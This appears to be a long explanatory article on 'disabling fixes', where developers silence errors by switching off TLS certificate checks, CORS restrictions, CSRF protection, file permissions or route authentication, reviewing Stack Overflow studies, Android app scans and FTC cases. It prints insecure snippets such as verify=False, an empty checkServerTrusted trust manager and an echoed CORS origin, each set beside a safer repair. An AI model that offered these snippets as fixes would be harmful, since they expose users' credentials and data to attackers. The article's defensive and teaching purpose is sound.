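# Disabling security controls to make errors disappear: from Stack Overflow answers to AI-written fixes

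## How a security check causes an error, and how switching it off removes the error

A security control is a check that refuses some requests or connections to protect data or users. Browsers, operating systems, web servers and programming libraries all contain such checks. For example, a web server refuses requests from a visitor who has not logged in, and a browser stops a page on one website from reading another website's data. The same checks also block actions that a developer wants, usually because someone has missed a step or set something up incorrectly. The program then fails and the developer sees an error message.

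The developer can find out why the check failed and correct the problem, which may take a minute or an afternoon, or switch the check off, which often takes one line. Either change removes the error, but switching the check off also lets an attacker's request through as easily as the developer's own. Switching off a check to remove an error is a *disabling fix*. Programmers have long shared such fixes on question-and-answer sites such as Stack Overflow, and language models that write code now produce them too.

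### Five controls

Five controls that developers meet in ordinary web work show the pattern:

| Control | What the check compares | Error the developer sees | Attack it stops | Change that silences it | Repair that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate verification | The server's certificate against the client's list of trusted issuers and the name the client asked for | `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` | Someone on the network path poses as the server | `verify=False` | Add the missing issuer to the client's list, or correct the server's certificate |
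| Same-origin rule, which CORS headers relax | The website a script came from against the websites the server admits | "blocked by CORS policy" in the browser console | Another website reads a logged-in user's data | A wildcard (`*`), or a header that repeats whatever website asks | A list of named websites |
| CSRF protection | The secret token in a request against the token the server issued | `403 Forbidden` when a form or script sends data | Another website submits a form in the user's name | `csrf().disable()` | Put the token in the form or in a request header |
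| File permissions | The account running the program against the file's owner, group and permission bits | `Permission denied` | Another account on the machine reads or alters the file | `chmod 777` | Give the file to the right account or group |
| Authentication on a route | The credential in a request against the sessions or keys the server recognises | `401 Unauthorized`, or an unexpected login page | A stranger reads or changes data | Marking the route public | Make the client log in and send its credential |

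In each row, the error appears because a security check refused something. Switching the check off removes the error, but it also removes the protection against attackers. The repairs keep the check on and change the developer's own request, file or server so that it passes.

### TLS certificate verification and the company proxy

When a program opens an encrypted connection over TLS (the protocol behind the "s" in https), the server sends a certificate, a file that ties a name such as www.python.org to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for such files, signs the certificate. According to the documentation for Python's `ssl` module, the client checks that the signature is correct and comes from an authority it trusts, that the certificate is still valid, and that it names the right host.

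Checking the name on a certificate matters as much as checking the signature, because anybody can obtain a genuine certificate for a domain they own. A client that checks the signature but not the name will accept that certificate from a server posing as a bank. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2023), a review of 69 papers, gives the example of a developer who sets the client to trust every server name, which lets an attacker impersonate the real server and collect the user's personal information.

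The error commonly occurs without an attacker. Suppose a developer at a large company writes a Python script that fetches orders from a supplier at `api.example.com`. The script uses Requests, a popular library for web calls, and sends a secret key with each call to identify the customer. The company inspects its employees' web traffic for malware and leaked documents. TLS would hide that traffic, so the company routes outgoing connections through a proxy. The proxy answers the script in the supplier's place, opens its own connection to the real supplier, and copies data between the two. To do this, it generates a certificate in the supplier's name and signs it under a root certificate that the company created for itself.

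The developer's browser works normally because the IT department has added the company root to the operating system's list of trusted authorities. According to Requests' *Advanced Usage*, the library verifies certificates by default "just like a web browser", but it normally uses its own list of public authorities instead of the operating system's, and its list does not include the company. The script stops with an `SSLError` that contains the words `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`. The check worked correctly, because someone other than the supplier answered in the supplier's name.

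Either of these edits ends the error:

```python
requests.get(url, verify=False)
requests.get(url, verify="/etc/ssl/company-bundle.pem")
```

Setting `verify=False` makes the library accept any certificate, while setting `verify` to a file path makes it trust the issuers in that file. CodeQL's *Request without certificate validation*, the help page for one rule in a code-scanning tool, lists `verify=False` as unsafe and a path to a certificate as a safe alternative. The file should hold both the company root and the usual public authorities, because it replaces the built-in list. With the company root alone, the script would fail again as soon as the laptop left the office network. The developer can leave the code unchanged by putting the path in the environment variable `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`, as explained in *SSL Cert Verification*, a chapter from an older edition of the Requests manual.

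If the developer takes the laptop to a hotel and joins a wireless network that an attacker runs, the attacker's machine can answer when the script calls `api.example.com`. It can then offer a certificate that the attacker made five minutes earlier.

With `verify=False`, Requests accepts the attacker's certificate. The connection is still encrypted, which would protect against someone who only listens, but the attacker is at the other end and can read the secret key the script sends. The attacker then passes the request on to the real supplier and returns the reply, altered or not, and the script prints the orders as usual. Requests warns about an unverified connection, but the developer has seen the same warning at the office every day.

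With the company's root certificate in place, the same attack fails. The attacker's certificate is not signed by the company or a public authority, and the attacker cannot get such a signature without stealing the company's private key or deceiving a public authority. The script stops with `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` before sending the secret key. The company can still read the traffic, as can anyone who steals its private key. But the company accepted that risk when it installed the proxy, whereas `verify=False` lets anyone on the network path read the traffic.

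If the script later moves to a server in a data centre with no proxy, the line also moves with it, and verification stays off even though the original error would not occur there.

A support case from the networking company Cisco shows why the repair can be hard to find. *Resolve Claude AI SSL Certificate Verification Failure in Visual Studio* describes a failure in Claude Code, a coding agent (a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code by itself), running as a code editor extension while Cisco's proxy decrypted the traffic. Claude worked in the browser on the same machine, and the company's root certificate was already in the machine's trust list. The extension still failed because it runs on Node.js, a JavaScript runtime that needed the certificate in a separate setting, `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`. Someone had already tried exempting the address from decryption and installing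 certificates in the editor, but neither had worked. Setting `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0`, the Node.js equivalent of `verify=False`, would have removed the error at the first attempt.

Requests has a similar problem when a program prepares a request and sends it in a separate step. The library can ignore `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE`, so the developer gets `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED` again. The fix, described in the Requests manual, is to merge the environment settings by hand. A developer who has not read that paragraph could reasonably conclude that trusting the company's root certificate does not work.

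### CORS headers loosen a rule that the browser already has

The obstacle that developers often call cross-origin resource sharing, or CORS, and want to turn off is an older rule, the same-origin policy. This policy prevents a script from one origin from reading a response from another. An origin is the combination of scheme, domain and port from which a browser loaded a page. The rule exists because browsers store login cookies and may attach them to requests for the site that set them, whichever page started the request. Without it, a page of puzzles could fetch a visitor's webmail and read it.

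CORS is a set of response headers that a server can use to make exceptions to the same-origin policy. PortSwigger's *CORS and the Access-Control-Allow-Origin response header* describes it as "controlled relaxation of the same-origin policy". WHATWG, the standards group that maintains the specification browsers follow for CORS, designed it as an opt-in. A server that sends no CORS headers is therefore in the strictest state, and the usual recipe for "turning off CORS" loosens the restriction by adding a CORS header.

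The error message does little to explain any of this. A typical one, reproduced in Advanced Web's *Is Access-Control-Allow-Origin*, ends with "No 'Access-Control-Allow-Origin' header is present on the requested resource." A hurried reader could take this for missing configuration. *Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS)*, on the web developer reference site MDN, adds that the browser deliberately keeps the details from the script, which learns only that something failed. The explanation appears only in the browser's developer console. The same request succeeds from a command line, because the browser is what enforces the rule, so the interface appears to fail only in the application.

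The shortest change is to send `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *`, where the asterisk allows every origin. This is sensible for public data but a poor choice for a server that relies on a firewall to keep strangers out. An employee's browser sits inside the firewall, so with the wildcard, any page the employee visits can try to read internal pages through it. Protecting such servers is one of the two reasons WHATWG gives for making CORS opt-in. The other is protecting credentials, meaning cookies and saved logins. If a script asks to send credentials and the server answers with `*`, the browser withholds the response from the script, even when the server also sends the header that allows credentials.

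A developer who adds the wildcard to an application with logins therefore gets a new error. Chrome's version, which cloudstreet-dev's *Credentials and Cookies* quotes, objects that the header "must not be the wildcard '*'" for a request of this kind. The server has to name an origin. When a script asks to read a response from another origin, the browser adds an `Origin` header to the request, which normally names the site the script came from, so the quickest way to comply is to copy that value into the reply:

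```js
// every website gets in
res.set("Access-Control-Allow-Origin", req.headers.origin);
res.set("Access-Control-Allow-Credentials", "true");

// only the sites on the list get in
res.set("Vary", "Origin");
if (allowed.includes(req.headers.origin)) {
  res.set("Access-Control-Allow-Origin", req.headers.origin);
  res.set("Access-Control-Allow-Credentials", "true");
}
```

Both versions send back the caller's origin, and for the developer's own site they produce the same result. The version without the comparison hands every website what the browser refuses to grant to a wildcard. (The `Vary` line tells caches that the reply depends on who asked, so that they do not serve one site's copy to another.)

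Even people who worry about the wildcard and the echoed origin can easily confuse them. In 2016, Craig Francis objected on a web-standards mailing list that developers were already recommending the wildcard header, and that a malicious site could then fetch a logged-in member's profile page and perhaps a CSRF token. A browser would refuse that read under the credentials rule. With an echoed origin the attack works, provided that the browser sends the member's cookie. Browsers' restrictions on third-party cookies now often stop it from doing so. These restrictions help least where the developer has loosened the cookie settings so that a front end on one domain can log in to a server on another, which is the same setup in which people run into the credentials error.

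Some CORS errors come from a one-character mistake. WHATWG's table of legal and illegal combinations includes one server that added a slash to the end of the right origin and another that wrote `True` instead of the required `true`. Browsers reject both responses. Deleting the slash would fix the first server, but allowing every origin with a wildcard would also remove the error there if the request carried no credentials.

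### CSRF protection

The same-origin policy stops a page from another origin from reading a response, but not from submitting a form. Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits this. *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, a chapter in the manual for Spring, a family of Java web frameworks, gives the example of a bank. A customer logs in, and the bank's site sets a cookie. Without logging out, the customer opens another website that contains a form addressed to the bank. The form already includes the attacker's account number, but the customer sees only a button marked "Win Money!". When the customer clicks it, the browser sends the form to the bank with the bank's cookie, and $100 leaves the account. A script could have submitted the form without a click.

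The forged request is identical to a genuine one, so the server needs something that the attacker's page cannot supply. The server puts a long random value, the token, into its own form and checks for that value when the form is submitted. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading the token, and the browser does not attach the token automatically as it does a cookie.

Spring Security, the security component of the Spring framework, checks requests that change data for a valid CSRF token by default. According to the *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* chapter of Spring's documentation for servlet applications, a filter loads the token it expects, compares it with the token in the request, and refuses the request if that token is wrong or absent. The developer then sees `403 Forbidden`, often on the first attempt to send data to a new application and before they have heard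 of CSRF. Even a Manning textbook on Spring Security disables CSRF protection in the chapters before the ninth whenever an example needs to accept a POST request, then explains in chapter nine what the protection is for.

The fixes are short. Several page-template tools for Java insert the token into forms automatically. For applications that run mostly as JavaScript in the browser, Spring now offers `csrf.spa()`, a setting as short as `csrf.disable()`, although the JavaScript must still read the token from a cookie and send it back in a header. If the `403` appears only after a pause, the user's session has probably expired, and the expected token was lost with it. A script that requests a new token when the user submits the form fixes this.

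Developers are also wrong to assume that an interface which accepts JSON, the text format most web interfaces use for data, cannot receive a forged form. The Spring maintainers show a form that sends plain text laid out so that the server reads it as valid JSON. If the server insists on the JSON content type, a cross-site request has to declare that type, so the browser first asks the server for permission, and by default the request fails there. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* accepts this as a defence in its own right, though CORS headers can undo it. A server that approves every origin, with credentials, grants that permission, so fixing a CORS error this way can remove CSRF protection from an application whose CSRF settings nobody has touched.

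### File permissions and public routes

On Unix-like systems, which run most web servers, every file has an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everybody else. These permissions determine who may read, write or execute the file. When a program opens a file, the system applies the permissions that match the account the program runs under. In a typical failure, a developer creates an upload folder under one account, the web server tries to save a picture there under another, and the log shows `Permission denied`.

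`chmod 777` lets the folder's owner, its group and everyone else read, write and execute, so the picture now saves. Each 7 is the sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. Every other account on the machine can now replace or delete what is in the folder, including the account of any badly written service that an attacker has taken over. If the developer applies the command to the whole application directory and everything inside it, the attacker can also rewrite the program that the web server runs and read the configuration file with the database password. A safer fix is to make the web server's account the owner of the upload folder only (`chown`), or to put the developer's and web server's accounts in one group and give that group write access. `chmod 777` can also cause new errors. OpenSSH, the standard tool for remote login, refuses to use a private key file that other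 accounts can read, so remote login can fail if the command is applied to everything in a folder that holds such a key.

A route is an address that a web server handles, such as `/api/orders`. A protected route checks each request for a credential that the server recognises, either a session cookie or a token. If it finds none, it returns `401 Unauthorized` or sends the visitor to a login page. The redirect can cause a confusing error, because a script that expected data receives the HTML of the login page and reports an unexpected `<`. Marking the route public removes the error, but it also opens the data to anyone who finds the address, which is easy because the application's own pages contain it. The right fix depends on whether the script never sent the credential, the credential had expired, or an automated test had skipped the login.

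Some routes, such as the login page, have to be public. When a client needs a CSRF token before it can log in, Spring suggests using `permitAll()` to open only the address that issues tokens. Applying `permitAll()` to every address leaves the application with no login check.

### What counts as a disabling fix

A change is a disabling fix when three things are true of it:

1. Something visibly failed because a security control refused it.
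2. The change removes the refusal and leaves its cause in place.
3. In that deployment, the control was protecting something.

Disabling fixes differ from code that was insecure from the start because they respond to a visible error. A Python programmer who calls the `SSLContext` constructor directly gets no certificate verification by default, according to the Python documentation, and so may never see an error. That code has the same vulnerability as `verify=False`, although nobody switched a check off. Mousavi and colleagues count any departure from a security library's specification as misuse, which includes both kinds of code and many other mistakes, such as badly chosen encryption.

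It is usually easy to tell whether a fix removes the cause of the error. If a program rejects a certificate because it doesn't trust the company's root certificate, adding that root to the trust list removes the cause, while `verify=False` skips the check. A fix can also disable a control only partly. Spring, for example, lets a developer exempt some addresses from CSRF protection, which is a disabling fix if browsers use those addresses.

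Quite a few changes that look alarming in the code don't count as examples of this problem, because the control wasn't protecting anything. Spring's maintainers recommend CSRF protection for any request that an ordinary user's browser could make, but say that developers will likely want to disable it for a service used only by non-browser clients. When one company's server sends invoices to another's, no browser is involved, so there is no cookie for a malicious page to exploit. A wildcard CORS header on a public weather feed exposes nothing secret. It is normal for a server to skip certificate checks on its *clients*, because most websites identify visitors by login and never ask them for a certificate. `verify=False` is also harmless between two programs on one developer's laptop that exchange invented data.

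People apply these exceptions too broadly. Browsers may still use an application that is "only an API" or that keeps no session data on the server. According to Spring, an application remains open to forged requests if it stores its login state in a cookie or uses the browser's built-in password prompt, because the browser attaches the credentials automatically. The attack doesn't work when a script has to add a token to a header, because a page from another site can't make the browser do that.

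The same line can therefore be a disabling fix in one deployment and a reasonable setting in another. A reasonable setting can become a disabling fix when somebody copies a test configuration to a live server or adds a web page to an interface that only a phone app used before. CodeQL's *Disabled Spring CSRF protection* marks `csrf.disable()` as an error, with a note that the setting is acceptable for services with no browser clients. A scanner that reads only the source code usually cannot detect whether a service has browser clients, so a raw count of such lines will include some that did no harm. How many depends on the kind of software in the sample.

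## What Stack Overflow answers recommended

A Stack Overflow thread usually shows what the developer was trying to do, which error appeared, what other people suggested and which suggestion the developer took. Readers vote answers up or down, and the asker can mark one as accepted to show that it solved the problem. Each up-vote on an answer earns its author ten points of reputation, which brings privileges such as the right to vote answers up at 15 points. Researchers have read and scanned these threads to find out how often the suggested change switched off a security control, and whether such answers received more votes or were accepted more often.

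### Java threads read by hand

Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, began with 22,195 threads that contained the words "Java" and "security". A program removed duplicates, threads with no accepted answer and threads whose question had a negative score. It then kept only threads containing both "public" and "class", two words that appear in most Java code. The researchers went through the rest themselves and discarded whatever had nothing to do with secure coding. They ended up with 503 threads from 2008 to 2016. (The preprint that Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2017) circulated under the same title has 497.)

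Of the 503 threads, 267 concerned Spring Security. Twelve threads dealt with its default CSRF check. In five of them the asker's program was failing, and all five askers accepted an answer that told them to call `http.csrf().disable()`. One of them, who had asked about logging users out, reported that the line had "solved the issue!!!" and added, "I have no idea why it was enabled by default".

Meng and colleagues conclude that developers were unaware of the threat. The comment is good evidence that the person who wrote it was unaware. For the other four, accepting the answer shows only that the program started working. They may have known what they were giving up, although nothing in the published account suggests it.

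Another 22 threads concerned TLS. In six of these, a Java program could not find a valid certificate for the server it was calling, the same kind of failure as Python's `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`. Two of the six askers accepted an answer that turned off verification, when they could have installed the missing certificate.

The researchers also examined ten TLS threads for vulnerabilities, and in nine of them the accepted answer trusted every certificate, every server name or both. (The preprint has nine of eleven.) Most trust-all code of this kind works in the same way. Java hands the server's certificate to an object called a trust manager, which raises an error if it finds something wrong. The answer supplies a trust manager whose checking method is empty:

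```java
public void checkServerTrusted(X509Certificate[] chain, String authType) { }
```

An empty method never raises an error, so every certificate passes. The example that Meng and colleagues print also makes this trust manager the default for Java's standard HTTPS connections. A developer who only wanted to reach one test server would therefore turn off certificate checks for the other servers the program reaches through those connections.

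### Failing programs and requests for code

The nine-in-ten figure does not measure the share of certificate errors that people "fixed" by disabling the check. Many of the askers were building a prototype before they had a certificate from a recognised authority, and some asked for code that would accept any certificate. One wanted "a quick solution for debugging purposes only". Another justified the request "because I'm only ever pointing to one server", but the client needs the check to confirm that it has reached that server.

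Threads that start from a failure give a more mixed picture, though there are very few of them:

| Threads | Accepted answers that switched the control off |
|---|---|
| Program failing, question about Spring's CSRF protection | 5 of 5 |
| Java client cannot find a valid certificate | 2 of 6 |
| TLS threads examined for vulnerabilities, with mixed purposes | 9 of 10 |

The two TLS rows can overlap only partly. The accepted answer left verification on for four of the six certificate errors but in only one of the ten examined threads, so at least three of the six are not among the ten. The ten are fewer than half of the 22 TLS threads in the sample.

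Only the two rows about failures show the disabling fix directly. They cover eleven threads, seven of which ended with the control off, and one asker choosing differently would have moved either row's percentage by at least 17 points. The threads show that askers repeatedly accepted the disabling fix, sometimes with delight, but eleven are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site.

It is also hard to separate questions about certificate errors from requests to turn off the check, since a developer who asks how to accept every certificate has quite possibly just met an error and not mentioned it. Sometimes the answer was safer than what the asker requested. One asker wanted a Java class that would "trust all" in order to send a file to an HTTPS service. The accepted answer instead explained how to add that server's certificate to a keystore, a file of certificates that the program trusts,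 so that the check stays on.

Meng and colleagues included only threads with an accepted answer, which left out everyone who gave up or solved the problem elsewhere. They also required the words "public" and "class", which probably excluded some threads that showed only a configuration file or a short fragment. They left out answers that looked insecure when the thread gave too little information about the program to be sure. This matters for CSRF, because disabling the protection is harmless in a service that no browser uses.

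### Who saw the answers

Meng and colleagues counted 17 threads with insecure accepted answers: the five on CSRF, the nine on TLS, and three that recommended outdated ways of storing passwords. By August 2017 these threads had 622,922 views in total. *Being the Developers' Friend* (Yao, Rahaman and colleagues, 2022), a later article that Meng co-wrote, splits the views by topic. One trust-all thread had 391,464 views, or 63% of the total. The five CSRF threads had 39,863, with 28,183 on one thread and 261 on the least-read.

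View counts are also weak evidence of use. They rise when someone copies the code, when someone reads the objection underneath and leaves, and when the same person comes back a month later having forgotten the syntax. Threads record what people offered and what askers and voters rewarded, but not who pasted the code into a program or whether it stayed there. Researchers who wanted to know that had to search applications for copies.

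### Votes, acceptance and reputation

A developer who cannot judge a security answer can still see its score, whether it was accepted, and its author's reputation. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) tested whether any of these would have led a reader to secure code.

The researchers searched Java-related threads for answers that called security libraries and found 25,855 pieces of code. That was too many to read, so they ran a clone detector, which finds near-identical passages, and kept only code that appeared at least twice. This left 2,657 groups containing 8,690 snippets, which they labelled by hand. They called a snippet insecure if it broke any rule on a fixed list, secure if it used a security library and broke none, and irrelevant otherwise. Of the groups, 587 were secure, 326 were insecure, 40 were mixed and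 1,704 were irrelevant. The labelled code came from 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones. An answer counted as insecure if it contained at least one insecure snippet.

| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Average views of the thread | 18,713 | 36,580 |
| Average reputation of the author | 18,654 | 14,678 |
| Share that askers accepted | 38% | 37% |

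The data do not show that voters preferred insecure code, but they do show that readers could not use an answer's score to avoid it. Chen and colleagues' summary includes the top row, which makes insecure answers look more popular. Their statistical test compares ranks instead of averages, so a few very popular answers cannot dominate it, and it found no significant difference in scores (p = 0.97). The difference in views was significant but tiny. If one picked a secure and an insecure answer at random, the insecure one would be in the more-viewed thread about 55 times in 100.

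Choosing only accepted answers would not have helped a reader avoid insecure code. Of 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same percentage as among all answers in the sample.

Answers from users with high reputation scores were somewhat less likely to be insecure. Of 208 answers by "trusted users", those with at least 20,000 points, 71 (34%) were insecure, compared with 47% of answers by everybody else. (The paper's introduction gives 26 of 72, a similar share.) Points earned by answering questions about screen layouts count the same as points earned on encryption. One Android expert with 17,700 points had posted nine insecure snippets, two of which trusted every certificate. The researchers found no sign that this person meant to mislead anyone.

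#### What the 70% figure for TLS includes

Chen and colleagues labelled 355 of the 505 TLS answers in their sample insecure, or 70%, the highest share for any topic they studied. Their criteria cover weak ciphers and old protocol versions as well as disabled certificate checks, so the figure doesn't count disabled checks alone. They also treat code that asks Java for "TLS" without a version number as insecure, even if it loads the right certificate and checks it properly. The criteria don't include Spring's CSRF setting, so the study provides evidence about disabling fixes only for TLS.

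The largest group of insecure answers consisted of 32 near-copies of one trust-all snippet, posted in reply to questions about setting up TLS or getting rid of TLS connection errors. Askers accepted 13 of the 32 (41%). One author warned readers not to use the code in production, and six other answers drew at least one comment about the danger. The remaining 25 had no warning.

The largest secure group held 65 copies of a snippet for logging in to Facebook from an Android app, and askers accepted 18 of them (28%). Many of those copies did not solve the asker's problem. Trust-all code stops a certificate error whatever caused it, while a repair has to match the cause. This may be why askers accepted trust-all code more often, but two groups are too few to prove it.

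#### Warnings from other users

Comments could in principle warn readers about insecure answers, which scores do not. The only significant difference Chen and colleagues found between secure and insecure TLS answers was that the insecure ones drew slightly more comments. Some of those comments will have been warnings, but as the 32 copies show, most readers of trust-all code would not have seen one.

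A newcomer who spots the problem also has few ways to point it out. Stack Overflow users need 125 reputation points to vote an answer down. Meng and colleagues describe a user with no reputation who warned that trusting all certificates is very dangerous. Another user, with 6,300 points, replied, "Once you have sufficient reputation, you will be able to comment". The reply did not address the danger. The researchers count it as cyberbullying, though it may have been only a reminder of the site's rules.

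Warnings seldom lead to a visible correction. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, found security-related comments on about 3.1 million posts, but only 98,139 of those posts (3%) also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share of corrections must be higher, because about two thirds of all code edits had no description and many security-related comments are not complaints. Even so, readers cannot assume that somebody has already fixed an old answer.

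### Python answers

Rahman, Farhana and Imtiaz (2019), in *Snakes in Paradise?*, covered far more answers by using a program instead of reading them. They collected all 44,966 answers, containing 529,054 blocks of code, to questions linked from Python files on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The program searched the blocks for the names of functions that programmers are known to use insecurely. It flagged 7.1% of all answers and 9.8% of the 7,444 accepted ones. In this study, the author's reputation made no difference to whether an answer was flagged.

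These shares are much lower than the 45% in Java, but Chen and colleagues looked only at code that used security libraries. Rahman and colleagues included answers on any subject, most of which involved no security controls.

Disabled certificate checks can account for only a small part of the Python total. *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption* (2024) reports that the program flagged 3,685 blocks across six insecure practices.

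The same 2024 paper lists insecure communication among the six categories, and Jallow and Bugiel count 624 blocks in it, behind 2,319 for code injection (running text from outside as if it were part of the program). So at most 17% of the flagged blocks, or about one in 850 of all blocks, could have switched off a certificate check. The real number may be well below that, because the category's total isn't broken down further. Searching for function names also doesn't distinguish answers about errors from answers to "how do I" questions, so none of these blocks can be counted as a disabling fix without reading the thread.

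Jallow and Bugiel repeated the Python study on data from June 2022, using the original code. The share of accepted answers with a flagged block had fallen from 9.8% to 2.2%. Insecure connections were as common as before, at 0.12% of all code blocks in both datasets. The number of blocks with insecure connections had fallen from 624 to 276, but the same filters also produced fewer than half as many blocks overall (239,575).

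The Java findings may have held up better than the headline Python ones. When Jallow and Bugiel repeated six studies on newer data, four gave significantly different results. The other two, both Java studies by Fischer and colleagues, held up on data from September 2023. Chen and colleagues took their rules for labelling code insecure from one of these two studies.

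## How the fix reached shipped software

Trust-all code in a forum answer can do harm once a developer ships it. Since 2012, researchers have searched released apps and public repositories for disabled security checks in two ways. Static analysis looks for known patterns in a program's code without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program, attacks its connections and records whether it rejects the compromised ones.

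Both methods can find a disabled check, but they seldom show why it was disabled. An empty trust manager looks the same whether a developer pasted it in to get past a certificate error, added it for a test and forgot it, or included it with a third-party library. The scans therefore count disabled checks regardless of origin, and nobody knows what share were introduced to make an error go away.

### Android apps and payment software in 2012

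In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (2012), Fahl, Harbach and colleagues ran MalloDroid, a static analysis tool they wrote, on 13,500 popular free Android apps. It flagged 1,074 apps for code that accepted every certificate or every server name. That is 8% of the sample and 17% of the apps that contained an `https` address, according to a passage quoted in Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*.

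The researchers then attacked 100 of the flagged apps by hand. They connected a phone to a Wi-Fi access point they controlled and answered the apps' connections with certificates that a correct client would refuse, including a self-signed one and a genuine one issued for an unrelated server name. The attack worked on 41 apps and yielded login details for PayPal, American Express and Facebook, among others. The other 59 contained suspicious code that the researchers failed to exploit.

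In the same year, Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, ran similar attacks on software other than browsers, including shopping carts, cloud tools and instant messengers. Libraries that Amazon and PayPal supplied to online shops accepted false certificates, as did Chase's Android banking app. An attacker running a malicious Wi-Fi network could have collected Chase customers' login details.

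Many of these flaws did not come from disabling a check to fix an error. Amazon's payment library for PHP used curl, a common tool for web connections, and the library's programmers tried to turn on the server-name check by setting the relevant option to `true`. The option took a number, and the correct value, which was also the default, was 2. PHP converted `true` to 1, which switched the check off. PayPal's programmers introduced the same bug while updating an earlier version that was already broken. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg (2012), discussed the criticism on the project's mailing list and traced it to this one option, which had three values but looked as though it had two.

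Georgiev and colleagues also saw many developers deliberately switch verification off while assuring users that the software supported encrypted connections. Others had switched it off for testing. The researchers don't count either group, so their work shows that disabling fixes were possible in important software but not how common they were. They found many flaws in intermediate libraries, such as the Apache Axis toolkit for web services. Developers who built on those libraries shipped flaws they hadn't written and couldn't easily repair.

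### A test setting that shipped

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, documented how a test setting ended up in released apps. In March 2014 it announced settlements with Credit Karma, which shows people their credit scores, and Fandango, which sells cinema tickets. Both companies had told customers that their apps protected personal data, but had released iPhone apps that did not verify certificates.

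Credit Karma had hired an outside firm to build its app. According to the FTC's complaint, the company let the firm use code that disabled certificate validation "in testing only", then failed to make sure the code was removed before release. The app handled Social Security numbers, passwords and credit reports. After a user warned the company, it fixed the iPhone app, but a month after the warning it released an Android app with the same flaw.

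Fandango's app went without the check for about four years. The company paid for security audits from 2011, but it limited them to attacks by someone who had the phone or the app's code, so the auditors never examined the connection. A security researcher eventually reported the flaw through Fandango's customer service form. The company's system classified the message as a password request and sent back a standard reply. Under the settlements, both companies had to set up security programmes and undergo outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

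Ordinary testing would not have caught the mistake at either company, because an app that accepts every certificate works normally with the real server. Catching it requires a negative test, in which the tester presents a false certificate and checks that the app rejects it. Georgiev and colleagues had already concluded in 2012 that proper testing during development should have exposed most of the flaws they found.

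### Code that is present and code that runs

If developers forget to remove test code, some released apps should contain trust-all code that never runs. *Danger is My Middle Name* (Onwuzurike and De Cristofaro, 2015) checked for this by applying static and dynamic analysis to the same 100 Android apps, 97 of which had at least 10 million downloads. It found TLS code in 93 of the 100.

| Flaw | Apps whose code contained it | Apps that connected during a live attack | Apps that leaked sensitive data |
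|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts any certificate | 46 | 23 | 9 |
| Accepts any server name | 48 | 29 | 11 |

Half of the apps with code for accepting any certificate refused the false certificate in the live attack. The researchers confirmed nine of these 23 as vulnerable all the same. Seven apps had trust-all code in ACRA, a library that sends crash reports, and two had it in an advertising library. The testers had not triggered either function. (Georgiev and colleagues had listed ACRA as insecure in 2012.)

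Onwuzurike and De Cristofaro suspect that developers of the remaining 14 apps wrote the trust-all code for testing and never removed it, but many companies scramble their released code, which made it hard to be sure. Unused trust-all code does no harm unless a later change calls it.

Searching the code overcounts because it includes checks that nobody uses, while a live attack undercounts because it misses features the tester doesn't open. *SMV-HUNTER* (Sounthiraraj, Sahs and colleagues, 2014) had combined the two methods on 23,418 apps, using static analysis to find suspicious apps and live attacks to confirm which were vulnerable.

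Onwuzurike and De Cristofaro also report that 91 of the 100 apps connected when the attacker's own certificate was on the phone's list of trusted issuers. Apps normally trust the issuers on that list, and company proxies depend on this, so the figure is not a count of broken checks. The nine apps that refused used *pinning*, which means the app accepts only a particular certificate or key for its server.

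Some of the classes known to accept every certificate have names that describe this behavior, such as `TrustEveryoneTrustManager` and `IgnoreCertTrustManager`. Whoever named them knew what the code did, but the developers who later included them in their apps may not have checked.

For testing, the researchers recommend leaving every check on and using a separate list of trusted issuers that contains the developer's own test certificate. If the developer forgets to switch back to the normal list, the released app refuses the real server, so the mistake is immediately obvious. Credit Karma's forgotten code instead made every connection succeed, so the mistake was not obvious.

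### Tracing Stack Overflow snippets into apps

None of these scans showed where the trust-all code had come from. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, tried to trace it by searching 1,305,820 free apps from Google Play for code that also appeared on Stack Overflow. They worked in five steps:

1. They took every Android question and answer from a March 2016 copy of the site and kept the code that used a security library. This gave them 3,834 distinct snippets.
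2. Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets from answers as secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, and used it on the snippets from questions. In its best test run it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. In total, 1,161 snippets (30%) were insecure.
3. Apps reach users as compiled code, while snippets are fragments of source text that often lack the parts they refer to. The researchers converted both into one common form, filling gaps in the snippets with placeholders. This worked for 85% of the snippets from answers and 67% of those from questions.
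4. They drew a *program dependency graph* for each method, the Java term for a named block of code. The graph's nodes are instructions, and its links show which instruction uses the result of which other one. Renaming a variable or reordering unrelated lines leaves the graph much the same, so an edited copy still matches. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The app's method also had to contain all of the snippet's fixed values and all of its calls to security libraries.
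5. Empty trust managers needed separate treatment, because a method with no instructions has no graph. For these, the researchers looked for empty methods with the names that Java gives to the certificate checks, such as `checkServerTrusted`.

Matching security code appeared in 200,672 apps (15.4% of those studied), and 196,403 of those apps had at least one insecure snippet. One snippet, the empty trust manager, appeared in 180,388 apps (13.8%). All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps (3.4%), and many of those snippets concerned encryption instead of certificate checks.

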